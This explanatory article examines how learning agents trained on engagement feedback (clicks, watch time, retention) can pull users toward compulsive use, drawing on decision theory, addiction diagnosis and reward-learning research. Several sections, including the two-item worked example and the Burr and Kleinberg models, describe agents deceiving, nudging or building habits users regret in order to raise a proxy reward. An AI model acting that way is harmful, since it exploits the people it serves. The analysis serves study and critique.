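# How learning agents trained on engagement feedback can steer users toward addictive and compulsive behaviour

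## Learning agents, engagement feedback and compulsive use

Video apps, news aggregators, mobile games, fitness trackers and chatbots often contain learning agents. A learning agent is software that picks something to show or do (a clip, a headline, a reminder, a difficulty level), records how the user responds and adjusts its later picks. In many products, the response that counts as success is a click, a minute of viewing, a return visit or a thumbs-up. These signals are called engagement feedback, and an agent that learns from them becomes better at eliciting them.

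Most people use such products because they get something out of them. But what a person does in the moment can differ from what she wants on reflection, and behavioural signals record only what she does. Researchers and clinicians have asked whether this gap allows learning agents to steer some people into use they regret or struggle to stop. Answering that question requires two fields that developed separately, the computer science of systems that learn from feedback and the psychiatry of people who lose control over an activity.

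### How an app picks the next clip

Suppose a woman opens a short-video app on the bus home. The catalogue holds millions of clips, too many to browse, so the app has to pick for her. A quick filter cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates. A model then estimates how likely she is to watch each one to the end, given the time of day, the clips she has finished before and the ones she has swiped away. The app plays the clip with the highest estimate, a forty-second cooking video, and she watches it twice. The model then raises its estimates for cooking videos for her and, a little, for people with similar histories. If she had swiped away after two seconds, it would have lowered them. At thirty seconds a clip, a half-hour ride gives the agent sixty rounds of choosing, observing and updating.

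Engineers chose the quantity to maximise, which in a feed is called the ranking objective. The learning procedure then found clips that raise it, including the cooking video, without any employee selecting them. Words like "chooses" and "learns" describe a calculation here and do not imply any intention, good or bad. The app recorded that the woman watched the cooking video twice, but nobody asked her how she wanted to spend the ride. If she had meant to read a book, the app would have no record of it.

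### Clicks, minutes and return visits

Three measures recur throughout the research. Click-through rate is the share of showings that lead to a click. If a site shows a headline to 1,000 readers and 30 open the story, the rate is 3%. Watch time is the number of minutes people spend viewing, per clip, per session or per day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set interval. If 100 people install a game and 20 open it on the thirtieth day, its day-30 retention is 20%. A product can score well on one measure and badly on another. A misleading headline gets clicks from readers who leave within seconds, which is one reason a firm might prefer watch time. A feed that fills users' evenings for a week may lose those users the week after, which shows up only in retention.

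Firms like these measures partly because they cost almost nothing, since the servers log every tap anyway. They are also plentiful. The woman on the bus produced sixty observations in half an hour, whereas she might answer a survey about her satisfaction once a year, if at all. The measures also track income. The News' *Is social media addiction real?* explains that people who stay longer see more advertisements, which earns the company more. The link is tighter when advertisers pay by the click, because the system that selects an advertisement weighs each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that this user will click. For a subscription product, retention is nearly equivalent to revenue.

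This can happen even if no one thinks clicks are what matters. Engineers commonly treat a click as a sign that the item was relevant to the user, and often it is. The click then serves as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people care about. How the agent learns has a large effect on how far the two can diverge and what the agent does with the difference.

### Bandit algorithms and reinforcement learning

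Bandit algorithms take their name from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with different, unknown payout rates must choose between playing the best machine found so far and trying others that may be better. A news site with ten possible headlines for a story has the same problem. A simple bandit algorithm keeps a running tally of clicks, shows the leading headline nine times in ten, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. More refined versions give extra trials to headlines with few showings, whose true click rate is still uncertain, or keep separate estimates for different kinds of reader. The standard versions score each showing by whether the reader clicks, on the assumption that the headlines shown have no lasting effect on the reader.

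Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The agent learns the value of an action in a given situation, including the rewards that arrive later. For a video app, the situation might include how long the session has lasted, what the viewer has just seen and how many days have passed since her last visit. Suppose viewers usually finish clip A and then close the app, but abandon clip B halfway and browse for another twenty minutes. A bandit algorithm rewarded for completed views will settle on clip A, while a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for total viewing will come to prefer clip B. Engineers set how far ahead the agent counts rewards, which is called its planning horizon, and a longer horizon has mixed effects. Once next month's visits count, clips that drive people to delete the app reduce the agent's reward. But any action that turns an occasional visitor into a nightly one increases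 it, by the same amount whether she returns because she enjoys the app or because she can no longer stop using it.

That last possibility follows from the set-up even if no one intends harm. We need evidence to tell whether it happens in practice, and that evidence is hard to interpret without carefully defining "can no longer leave it alone".

### Heavy use, habit, compulsion and addiction

Heavy use refers only to quantity. Someone who plays a game with friends for six hours on a Saturday, enjoys it and stops for dinner is just a heavy user that day. Habitual use starts without a conscious decision. The woman on the bus, for example, may open the app automatically whenever she sits down. Many habits serve people's goals, such as doing a language lesson every morning after breakfast. Compulsive use continues against the person's own intention and is hard to stop, so it is clearest when they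 try to cut down. Behavioural addiction is a clinical condition in which a person loses control over an activity and continues it despite harm.

For games, the World Health Organization (WHO) has written that condition down. Its International Classification of Diseases, the catalogue that health services use to record illness, has included gaming disorder since the eleventh revision, ICD-11. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the disorder is a pattern of gaming with three features:

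- impaired control over gaming;
- increasing priority for gaming, to the point where it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities;
- continuation or escalation of gaming despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area, and it would normally have been evident for at least twelve months. Typical signs of impaired control include failed attempts to cut down and playing for longer than planned. *Gaming disorder*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), adds that the gaming may be continuous or come in recurrent episodes, and that a clinician must rule out a better explanation, such as a manic episode or the effects of a drug. The three features do not include a number of hours. ICD-11 lists hazardous gaming, which raises the risk of harm, separately from the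 disorders.

The share of players counted as "addicted" depends heavily on the diagnostic threshold, so a headline figure means little unless the reader knows which test was used. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Its proposed test requires any five of nine criteria, including preoccupation and withdrawal symptoms. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* reports the objection that two people can therefore receive the same diagnosis with few symptoms in common. Another objection is that some criteria don't distinguish gamers with the disorder from those without it. Both groups, for example, say they play to escape bad moods. ICD-11 requires all of its core features to be present together. *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* cites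 a Korean comparison in which 32.4% of a group of high-risk adolescents met the DSM-5 criteria and 6.4% of the same group met the ICD-11 criteria.

Very few activities have a diagnosis. ICD-11 names two disorders due to addictive behaviours, gambling disorder and gaming disorder. They share the same core criteria, and a clinician can specify either as predominantly online or offline. Gambling is the older entry, and *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11* notes that the previous revision listed it among the habit and impulse disorders. Compulsive sexual behaviour, which can include the use of pornography, also has a diagnosis, but WHO classes it as an impulse control disorder. Social media use has no diagnosis. Neither do online shopping or compulsive browsing and video streaming, although news.at's *Lancet-Kommission fordert Regeln gegen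 digitale Suchtfallen* reports that a commission of experts convened by the journal *The Lancet Psychiatry* holds that these can do considerable harm.

ICD-11 does have a residual category, "other specified disorder due to addictive behaviours", and Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that problematic social media use may belong there. *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents* raises the same possibility and cites surveys in which about one adolescent in ten meets criteria for such use. A comment in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, *Problematic Generative AI Use* (2026), calls chatbots the next frontier of problematic internet use, but ICD-11 has no named entry for problematic chatbot use either.

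Social media addiction has no official definition, so researchers have mostly adapted the one used for drugs and alcohol. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* describes the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, which covers six elements of addiction: salience (how much the activity occupies a person's mind), tolerance (needing more of it), mood change, conflict, withdrawal and relapse. A version for social media in general has become one of the most widely used instruments. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* argues, from data on two such scales, that the first two elements do not identify people with a problem. That seems right, since a keen amateur photographer thinks about her feed a lot and spends more time on it as her interest grows. High scores in a study may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm, so the answers about conflict and relapse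 deserve more weight than the total.

### Four questions for every study

The claim that an app's algorithm is addictive bundles together several claims, and people often quote evidence for one of them as though it settled the rest. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Did the learned system raise use?
2. Did the extra use run against users' goals?
3. Did use become hard to stop?
4. Was learning from feedback the cause, rather than fixed design or the content itself?

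A hypothetical trial shows how much the answers can differ. A video company randomly assigns half of its users to a feed ordered by posting time and the other half to a learned feed. The clips and the rest of the app are the same for both groups. After a month, the first group watches an average of 40 minutes a day and the second watches 50. Because the assignment was random, there is little doubt that the learned feed raised use.

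Three hypothetical people in the second group all add to the ten minutes, and all are successes for an agent rewarded for watch time. One is learning the guitar and plays along every evening with good lessons that the feed has begun to show him. Another wants to be asleep by eleven but keeps watching until half past. Her extra minutes run against her goals, yet she deletes the app when her exams approach and hardly misses it. The third has deleted the app four times, reinstalled it within days each time, and started to miss shifts at work. Researchers can tell the guitarist from the late sleeper only by asking people what they want, or by offering them a way to limit themselves and seeing who takes it. They have to follow attempts to stop to identify the third person. Even he would not yet qualify for a diagnosis under the ICD-11 standard for games, because one month is far short of the twelve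 it calls for.

Cause is what studies establish least often. The invented trial does better than most because only the ordering of clips differs between the groups, but it doesn't show whether a human editor's ordering would have added the same ten minutes. Companies seldom change one thing at a time in real products. According to news.at, the *Lancet Psychiatry* commission lists endless scrolling, personalised algorithms and intrusive notifications together as ways platforms prolong use. Of these, only personalised algorithms have to learn. Endless scrolling works the same way for every user, even if the clips come in random order. The commission also points out that gambling and gaming problems existed long before the internet, so content and fixed design can evidently keep people engaged without a learning agent.

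Causation may also run the other way. People who are lonely or sleeping badly may watch more as a result, and the agent then learns to serve what they watch. Surveys that find heavy use and low mood in the same people cannot separate the two directions. A 2026 series in *The Lancet*, reported in ETV Bharat's *The Lancet* (2026), drew on 121 reviews covering nine million people under 25 and defined problematic use by addiction-like patterns rather than hours online. It found consistent links with poorer mental health, worse sleep and less physical activity, but describes the links as modest and the evidence as too uncertain to establish cause and effect. It adds that the companies hold the most valuable data on how their platforms affect users.

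A finding that average use did not rise can also mislead. WHO notes that gaming disorder seems to affect only a small proportion of players, and if feeds also harm only a small proportion of users, average use is a poor measure of that harm. If two users in a hundred begin to watch three hours more a day and the other ninety-eight each watch four minutes less, the average falls slightly, and a company that tracked only the average would conclude that its new feed had reduced use.

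## How the feedback loop can pull use away from users' goals

Whether a learning agent serves its user depends on how its reward relates to what the user wants. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) use decision theory to analyse this relation in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. They treat the software and the user as two agents with their own goals, where the software earns its reward only when the user does something, such as click, buy or exercise. Their paper explains how feedback from clicks could move people away from what benefits them, and in some cases towards compulsive use. It is conceptual and reports no experiment, so other work has to establish how often that happens.

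### One formula, two agents

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of what the chooser believes and what it values. The standard formula weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

Here a is an action, sᵢ is the present situation and each sⱼ is a situation that might follow. P is the probability of sⱼ if the agent takes a, and U is the value of sⱼ to the agent. The total, EU, is the expected utility of a, and an ideal agent takes the action with the highest EU.

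In the video app on the bus, each action is a clip, which the woman either finishes or swipes away. Suppose the agent receives one point for each clip she finishes. If she has a 60% chance of finishing a forty-second cooking video and a 20% chance of finishing a ten-minute lecture, the cooking video earns 0.6 points on average and the lecture earns 0.2, so the agent plays the cooking video. If its engineers instead give it one point per minute of each finished clip, the cooking video earns 0.4 points on average and the lecture earns two, so the agent plays the lecture. The new reward changes the agent's choice even though its beliefs about her are the same.

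Burr and colleagues apply the same formula to the woman, who also has beliefs and values. She can watch, swipe or close the app, and she may value a laugh, some rest or a chapter of her book. She and the agent cooperate when the same outcomes score well for both, and compete when their scores diverge. Most apps involve some cooperation and some competition. She and the agent both gain when she finds a clip she enjoys, but only the agent gains if she keeps watching and misses her stop.

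Neither users nor learning agents work out all the consequences of their choices. People have limited time, information and attention, so they rely on shortcuts such as taking the top item on a list or copying what others picked. Economists call these limits bounded rationality. Many learning agents also take a shortcut by storing an estimate of the reward that each action brings in each situation, without calculating the consequences that produce it. Such an agent can find a way of presenting content that keeps tired people engaged at midnight and continue using it, even though nothing in the software represents tiredness.

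### Coercion, deception, trading and nudging

An agent can raise its reward by acting on different parts of the user's decision. Coercion removes some of her options or attaches conditions to them. An app coerces her mildly if it makes her watch an advertisement before a clip or requires personal data before letting her in. Deception leaves her options unchanged but gives her false beliefs about their outcomes. If a headline describes a story that the page does not contain, a reader who clicks has chosen sensibly given what she read, but she gets nothing from it.

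Burr and colleagues class everything else as persuasion, which they divide into trading and nudging. In trading, the agent estimates what the user wants and offers something that benefits both sides, such as a relevant article in exchange for a click. It need not share her goals, because it serves them to earn its own reward. In nudging, a term they take from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the agent relies on her mental shortcuts. It changes the order, timing or emotional associations of the options while leaving what she stands to gain or lose from each much the same. A nudge may help her, like a bedtime reminder that arrives while she can still act on it, but it may also get her to click on something worse than she would have chosen with more thought.

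Every app nudges its users to some extent, because it has to present options in some order. A learning agent can try many presentations and keep the ones that get the most engagement, which may favour the most compelling offer over the most relevant one. Burr and colleagues cite experiments on 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Tailoring evidently changes behaviour, but these figures don't measure whether buyers were glad of their purchases, so the extra sales could be good trades, harmful nudges or a mixture.

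In all of these categories, the user's beliefs and values stay fixed. Burr and colleagues use the term second-order effects for lasting changes in the user herself, which alter P or U in her version of the formula. Someone whose feed consists mostly of angry posts may come to overestimate how common anger is, which is a change in P. Someone who finds a funny clip almost every time she opens an app may come to want the app more, which is a change in U. Burr and colleagues treat behavioural addiction as an extreme change in U. An agent can cause such changes without earning any reward for them, because it controls what a user sees for months.

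### What a click leaves out

The agent's data often doesn't distinguish a good trade from a harmful nudge, though the difference matters a great deal to the user. A reader who opens a story for her job and one who can't resist it produce identical clicks, just as the guitarist's extra minutes and the late sleeper's earned the same reward for an agent trained on watch time. Over many rounds, the agent could learn what its users want, what they can't resist, or a mix of both. For instance, a model trained on BBC readers' clicks ranked several tabloids as more appealing than the BBC.

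Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the data are skewed towards what people can't resist. She draws on a common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic reactions and slow, deliberate judgement. Fast reactions are easier to predict because they are more frequent, more immediate and more consistent from person to person. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn people's reactions more readily than their judgements. This is a position paper with no new measurements, so the size of the skew is still unknown. It probably differs between a feed of ten-second clips and a shop that sells washing machines.

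The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues have proposed agents that stay uncertain about what people value and act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Burr and colleagues find the idea worth exploring but doubt that it would let an agent infer people's goals from engagement data. People act on both impulse and deliberation, so the agent would still need to know which to serve, and some users may have no settled goal for it to find. Other researchers have formally modelled this split between impulse and deliberation. Lerman favours asking people directly what they want on reflection, for example through surveys inside the app.

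### Loops that grow and loops that close

In engineering, a positive feedback loop is one in which a change strengthens its own cause. Such a loop makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its loudspeaker. It can also produce a long evening of watching videos, if each one leaves the viewer wanting another. In a negative feedback loop, a change sets off a response that cancels it. For example, someone who wonders when the chemist closes looks it up on a search engine, reads the answer and leaves because she has what she needed. A quick departure can be a sign of success for a search engine, but it reduces the reward for a feed that is rewarded for each minute of use.

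A positive feedback loop can increase use without making it grow forever, and the size of the increase depends on the loop's strength. Suppose, for illustration, that each video a person watches has a 50% chance of prompting her to watch another. Her average session is then two videos (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). At 80% the average is five videos, and at 90% it is ten. Raising the chance from 80% to 90% therefore doubles her average viewing, although each recommendation is only slightly more effective.

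That loop lasts for an evening, but a slower one runs over weeks and months because the agent and the user both change. A user discovers a kind of clip she likes and comes back for more. Her clicks train the agent to show her more of them, which gives her further reason to come back. Burr and colleagues think this could increase use and perhaps end in addiction. They describe a similar loop for political beliefs, in which a reader clicks on articles she agrees with, receives more extreme ones and shifts her views to match. The evidence they report for that loop is mixed, and it may explain little of the polarisation that occurs. In the United States, for example, polarisation grew faster among people over 75 than among adults under 40, although the older group uses the internet less.

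### How users learn from rewards

The slower loop works only if people learn from rewards roughly as the software does. Neuroscientists explain much of this learning with the reward-prediction error, which Dudhabhate and Costa define as the difference between expected and experienced value (*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 2026). In the simplest models, a person's new expectation equals her old one plus a fraction of the error. If she expects 10 likes for a photo and gets 30, the error is 20, and with a fraction of one tenth she will expect 12 next time. If she gets exactly 10, her expectation stays the same. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a review, explains that for learning to occur, a reward must be unexpected as well as paired with a signal. In monkeys, brief bursts of activity in neurons that release dopamine track this error closely.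 Dudhabhate and Costa call the theory that dopamine signals this error one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, but note that it remains controversial.

People soon stop being surprised by a reward that always arrives, but uncertain rewards keep producing prediction errors, as Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) note in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*. If refreshing a feed turns up something good half the time, the most accurate expectation is one half, so every refresh is either better or worse than expected. Burr and colleagues compare gambling with pulling down a phone screen to refresh it, which may or may not bring a new notification. Persistent surprise cannot fully explain why people keep refreshing, because the good and bad surprises cancel out on average. It also does not require a learning agent, since a feed in order of posting would be good on some refreshes and dull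 on others.

Such rewards can cause problems even for people who have nothing wrong with them. Burr and colleagues borrow the idea of a "failure mode" from the neuroscientist David Redish. Humans evolved opioid receptors that help them recognise things of value. Heroin activates those receptors directly, producing euphoria without anything of value, so it exploits a weakness in how healthy receptors work. Burr and colleagues ask whether a stream of personalised rewards could do something similar to healthy systems for learning and choice. The comparison with heroin is loose, since a video reaches the brain by the same route as any other pleasure.

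Brain scans suggest that likes act as rewards. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* (2023) describes an experiment in which 32 teenagers looked at photos in an imitation of Instagram. Their nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in processing rewards, was more active when they saw their own photos with many likes than with few. A group of 26 university students showed the same pattern. Praise from a friend might well have the same effect, so the scans are not evidence of addiction.

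### Likes and the timing of posts

Posting records give a better idea of how these rewards affect behaviour outside a scanner. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, using a model first developed for animals such as rats that press a lever for food. The rat must choose how long to wait between presses. Pressing quickly takes more effort, but waiting delays the next pellet, and the rat loses more by waiting when pellets have been plentiful. In a simple version of the model, a wait of τ carries an effort penalty of C/τ and a delay penalty of R × τ, where C sets how much effort counts and R is the average reward per unit of time. The total penalty is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so a fourfold rise in R halves the best wait. With posts in place of lever presses and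 likes in place of pellets, the model predicts that people will post again sooner when their recent posts have received many likes.

The learning model described the behaviour of about 70% of the 2,039 Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady rate. People waited about 18% less between posts, a difference of about eight hours, when their estimated recent reward rate was high rather than low. On three other forums, with 2,127 users in all, the gaps were 8% shorter for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening.

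Other factors could explain the pattern in records like these. A holiday, for example, can give someone both better photos, which attract more likes, and more occasions to post. To test the effect of likes, the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. Posts received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. The order varied between participants, who believed the likes came from other users. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes can speed up posting, at least over 25 minutes. Lindström and colleagues add that their data do not directly show whether intense use is addictive.

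Sensitivity to likes may be a poor sign of compulsion. A person who posts less when they get fewer likes is adjusting to circumstances, whereas compulsive use continues regardless of the response. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same model to 16,613 Instagram users and estimated a learning rate 44% higher in adolescents than in adults. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, which is small compared with the variation within each group. Adolescents also posted less often than adults, every 2.2 days on average compared with every 1.3 days, and a higher learning rate implies that they would lose interest sooner if the likes stopped. In an experiment with 194 people, a cut in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults', but the researchers found no age difference in its effect on posting speed.

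*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) adds a habit component to reward learning, under which people keep posting at their recent rate however many likes they get. Among 2,696 Twitter users, models that combined learning with habit fitted better than models with only one of them. In part of the sample, the combined models also did better than the model used by Lindström and colleagues. Habit carried more weight in people who posted often. The habit component comes closer to describing use that persists without reward, but many habits suit the people who have them, and Turner and colleagues found no link between the weight of habit and wellbeing.

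These studies are about posting rather than watching, and the likes came from other people or the experimenters. They support the claim that rewards can increase use, but they do not test an agent that learns which rewards to supply.

### A worked example with two items

An invented example shows what can happen when the user and the agent both learn. An app has two items to offer a user. Item A serves her goal, and she clicks on it 10% of the times the app shows it. Item B is something she regrets, and her click rate for it is 8% + 10% × h, where h is the strength of her habit, from 0 to 1. The habit starts at 0, and after each round of 1,000 showings h becomes 0.9h + 0.1 × (the share of showings that went to B). If B's share stays fixed, h approaches that share. B's click rate exceeds A's once h passes 0.2, because 8% + 10% × 0.2 is 10%.

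The first case is a shortsighted agent, which compares the two current click rates and shows the item with the higher one, except in a fixed share of showings that it uses to test the other item. If it tests B in 10% of showings, her habit climbs towards 0.1 and B's click rate never exceeds 9%, so A stays ahead. If it tests B in 30% of showings, her habit climbs towards 0.3. After round 11 her habit is 0.206, B's click rate rises just above 10%, and the agent switches to B. B then fills 70% of her showings, and its click rate climbs towards 15%. Engineers include such tests so that an agent can correct its mistakes, but here showing B in tests builds her habit and so raises the click rate that the tests measure.

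An agent with a longer planning horizon can accept early losses for later gains. The table compares an agent that shows only B with one that shows only A.

| Round | Habit at start | Clicks on B | Running total, only B | Running total, only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 90 | 170 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 99 | 269 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 107 | 376 | 400 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 114 | 490 | 500 |
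| 6 | 0.41 | 121 | 611 | 600 |

Showing only B earns fewer clicks than showing only A in each of the first three rounds, but its total is ahead by the sixth. An agent would therefore choose A if it counted rewards over five rounds and B if it counted six. B's click rate eventually approaches 18%, so showing her only B, which she regrets, earns the app nearly twice as many clicks as showing her only A.

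The outcome also depends on the habit she starts with. If she arrives with a habit of 0.25 from another app, B's rate is 10.5%. The cautious agent then settles on B for good, showing it on the 90% of occasions not used for tests, and her habit grows towards 0.9. Undoing the change is slow. From a full habit, she would need sixteen rounds without B before h fell below 0.2, whereas three rounds of only B would raise it from zero to above 0.2.

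The example's most important assumption is that seeing B makes her more likely to click on it. If she tired of B instead, no agent rewarded for clicks would settle on it. The example also assumes that she never leaves. If enough users left, showing A would bring more clicks, although at the long-run rates the app could lose four users in nine by showing B and still get as many clicks as from A. Two further assumptions are that her regret doesn't show up in the data and that the shortsighted agent knows the current click rates exactly. If it relied on averages since the start, the 30% tests would take 29 rounds to make it favour B. Finally, the example shows drift rather than compulsion, since even with a full habit she passes over B 82% of the time. Researchers have trained agents on simulated users to test whether the agents discover such strategies for themselves.

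### Putting a brake on the loop

Burr and colleagues suggest adding negative feedback as a remedy. A news feed could occasionally show opinions a reader doesn't usually see, and an app could reduce rewards for users at risk of addiction or limit how much they consume. In the invented example, showing B at most a fifth of the time would be enough, because her habit would then never pass 0.2. However, someone would first have to find out that B is the item she regrets.

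One objection that Burr and colleagues raise to their own proposal concerns autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own behaviour. A company that quietly limits what a user sees bypasses her deliberation, even if the result is better for her, and she may not want the help. A gentler option is a prompt that makes her stop and think, such as a question before she shares an upsetting story. Some philosophers accept such prompts because they invite reasoning, while others object that they still treat people as unable to reason unaided. The prompts have an advantage over hidden limits because the user can see and ignore them.

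The other obstacle is revenue, because an agent that gets fewer clicks earns its owner less money. In the example, switching from only B to only A would eventually reduce clicks by four ninths. Burr and colleagues doubt that companies would accept such losses under their present revenue model, so they think regulation or a different model may be necessary. But a regulator would face the same problem as the engineers, because a rule that protects users' goals has to specify which of their conflicting wants count as goals.

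They were also unsure whether there was an addiction for the remedy to prevent. In 2018 they judged that there was too little evidence to settle whether repeated use of these systems exploits failure modes in the brain. One study they cite had reported signs of disordered Facebook use, but its participants were college students and it used a modified version of the criteria for substance dependence. Several reviews they cite found too little support to conclude firmly that excessive social media use could result in behavioural addiction.

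## Models of users who act against their own goals

The two-item example assumed, without explanation, that a user would click on item B despite regretting it. Economists and computer scientists have built models that explain such behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. Because it observes only their behaviour, it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users. Its users can end up worse off even though nobody is trying to profit at their expense.

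### An impulsive system and a reflective one

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped that someone would take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, which happens with probability p (the content's "moreishness"), the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. System 2 is reflective. It gets an average value of v from each item for as long as it wants more, and after each item it still wants more with probability q (the content's "span"). For every item, the model subtracts W, the value of what the user would otherwise have done with the time. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave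 only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

Two formulas follow:

Average items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wants, each of which gains her v − W. The second term covers the overrun, where each item loses her W. The table shows what happens as p rises when q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1.

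| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The session in the last row would never happen, because System 2 decides whether to open the app. It expects the overrun, so at p = 0.95 she stays away. A platform that kept raising p would see her sessions grow from 10 items to 19 and then stop. The tipping point is p = 10/11, where she watches 20 items on average and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p can vary, the value of p that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. The model offers an explanation for why some people use an app heavily and then suddenly delete it.

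To protect herself, the user must correctly predict what a visit will be worth to her, but she does not need to know p or q. If she still expected the feed she had at p = 0.5, she would keep opening the app at p = 0.95 and lose 9 each time.

The platform could also have lengthened her sessions from 11 items to 19 by finding content that held her interest for longer. With p still at 0.5 and q at about 0.944, she would watch 18 wanted items and 1 unwanted item, for a net value of 17. If p rises to 0.9 instead, the net value is 1. The average session is 19 items in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from session length alone which change it has made.

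### When more engagement helps

Engineers can change p, q and v only indirectly, through things they can observe, such as the topic or length of the clips, and all three quantities may shift together. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach its content manifold. Whether more engagement helps the user depends on the shape of that set.

When no item is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, the items differ mainly in span, so the longest sessions are also close to the best ones. Kleinberg and colleagues bound the user's loss in this case. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.1, every item type has an average value within 0.05 of 2, and the user's best session averages ten items, then maximising engagement reduces her net value of roughly 10 by at most about 1.2. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

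Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 when p = 0 to 2.4 as p approaches 1, and that q and W are as before. Her net value rises from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5, where her sessions average 11 items. Up to that point, increasing engagement also benefits her. Beyond it, her sessions keep getting longer but her net value falls, reaching zero at an average of about 24 items. A platform that banned everything moreish would leave her better off than one that maximised session length, but worse off than one that stopped at p = 0.5.

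Engagement can be a misleading measure even when system 1 plays no part. With p = 0, a user who watches ten items worth 2 each has a net gain of 10. If the platform replaces them with twenty items worth 1.4 each, her session doubles in length and her net gain falls to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The user chooses every item, so she isn't hooked, but she takes longer to get what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that produces the longest sessions differs from the content that is best for the user, it has either higher moreishness or a longer span with lower value than the best content.

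The theorem does not determine which kind of content a real learning agent will favour. If Lerman is right that quick reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, agents will tend to find moreish content first, though that also depends on what people upload.

Menus can have a similar effect. If each suggested video has an independent 10% chance of triggering system 1, a list of ten has a 65% chance of triggering it. A longer list also gives system 2 better options, so the ideal length balances the two effects. In most of the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the list that maximised engagement was at least as long as the one that was best for the user, but they also constructed an exception.

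Breaks have the opposite effect. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder to pause, which has no value, never triggers system 1 and does not satisfy her wish for content. In the feed with p = 0.9, the reminders cut the average session from 19 items to about 15, reminders included, and raise her net value from 1 to 4.6. In the feed with p = 0.5, they lower her net value from 9 to about 8, because she was staying only a little too long and the reminders waste her time. Requiring breaks on every app would therefore help some users and mildly annoy others.

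### Habit stock and the rational addict

The user in this model is the same person on every visit, however much she watched yesterday. The standard economic model of addiction starts from the lasting effect of past use. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that present enjoyment depends on a stock built up by past consumption. In its simplest form, the habit stock follows

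Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + Cₜ

where Cₜ is consumption in period t, Sₜ is the stock at the start of that period and δ is the share of it that fades each period. If δ is 0.1 and someone watches for one hour every day, the stock rises towards 10. If she then stops, it takes seven days to fall by half. The habit in the two-item example followed the same rule on a different scale. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, have fitted a version of this model to viewing logs.

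A harmful addiction has two properties in the model. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads to consuming more later. Tolerance means that the same amount gives less satisfaction to someone who has consumed more in the past. An invented example shows how both can hold at once. Before a woman has any habit, an evening without an app is worth 10 to her and an evening with it is worth 12. After a year of heavy use, the figures are 3 and 8. Her evenings are now worse with or without the app, but the app adds 5 where it used to add 2, so she has more reason to open it.

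Becker and Murphy assume that a user foresees how her use will harm her later. The full price of an hour is whatever she pays for it plus that later harm, and she spends the hour only if it is worth the full price to her. They claim that even strong addictions are usually rational in this sense. Their examples of addictions include work, music, television and religion as well as cocaine, and their theory allows for beneficial addictions too.

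In the model, similar people can also end up consuming very different amounts. When reinforcement is strong, there can be a threshold level of the stock below which consumption falls to zero and above which it rises towards a high level. A divorce or a lost job can push someone across the threshold. Becker and Murphy also predict that people end strong addictions abruptly rather than by tapering off.

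Under these assumptions, a larger supply of clips does not wrong the addict. If an app adds better clips, she can still follow her old plan, so she will watch more only if she prefers a life with more watching. This holds whether a person or a learning agent picked the clips, and there is no more reason to regulate her feed than her record collection.

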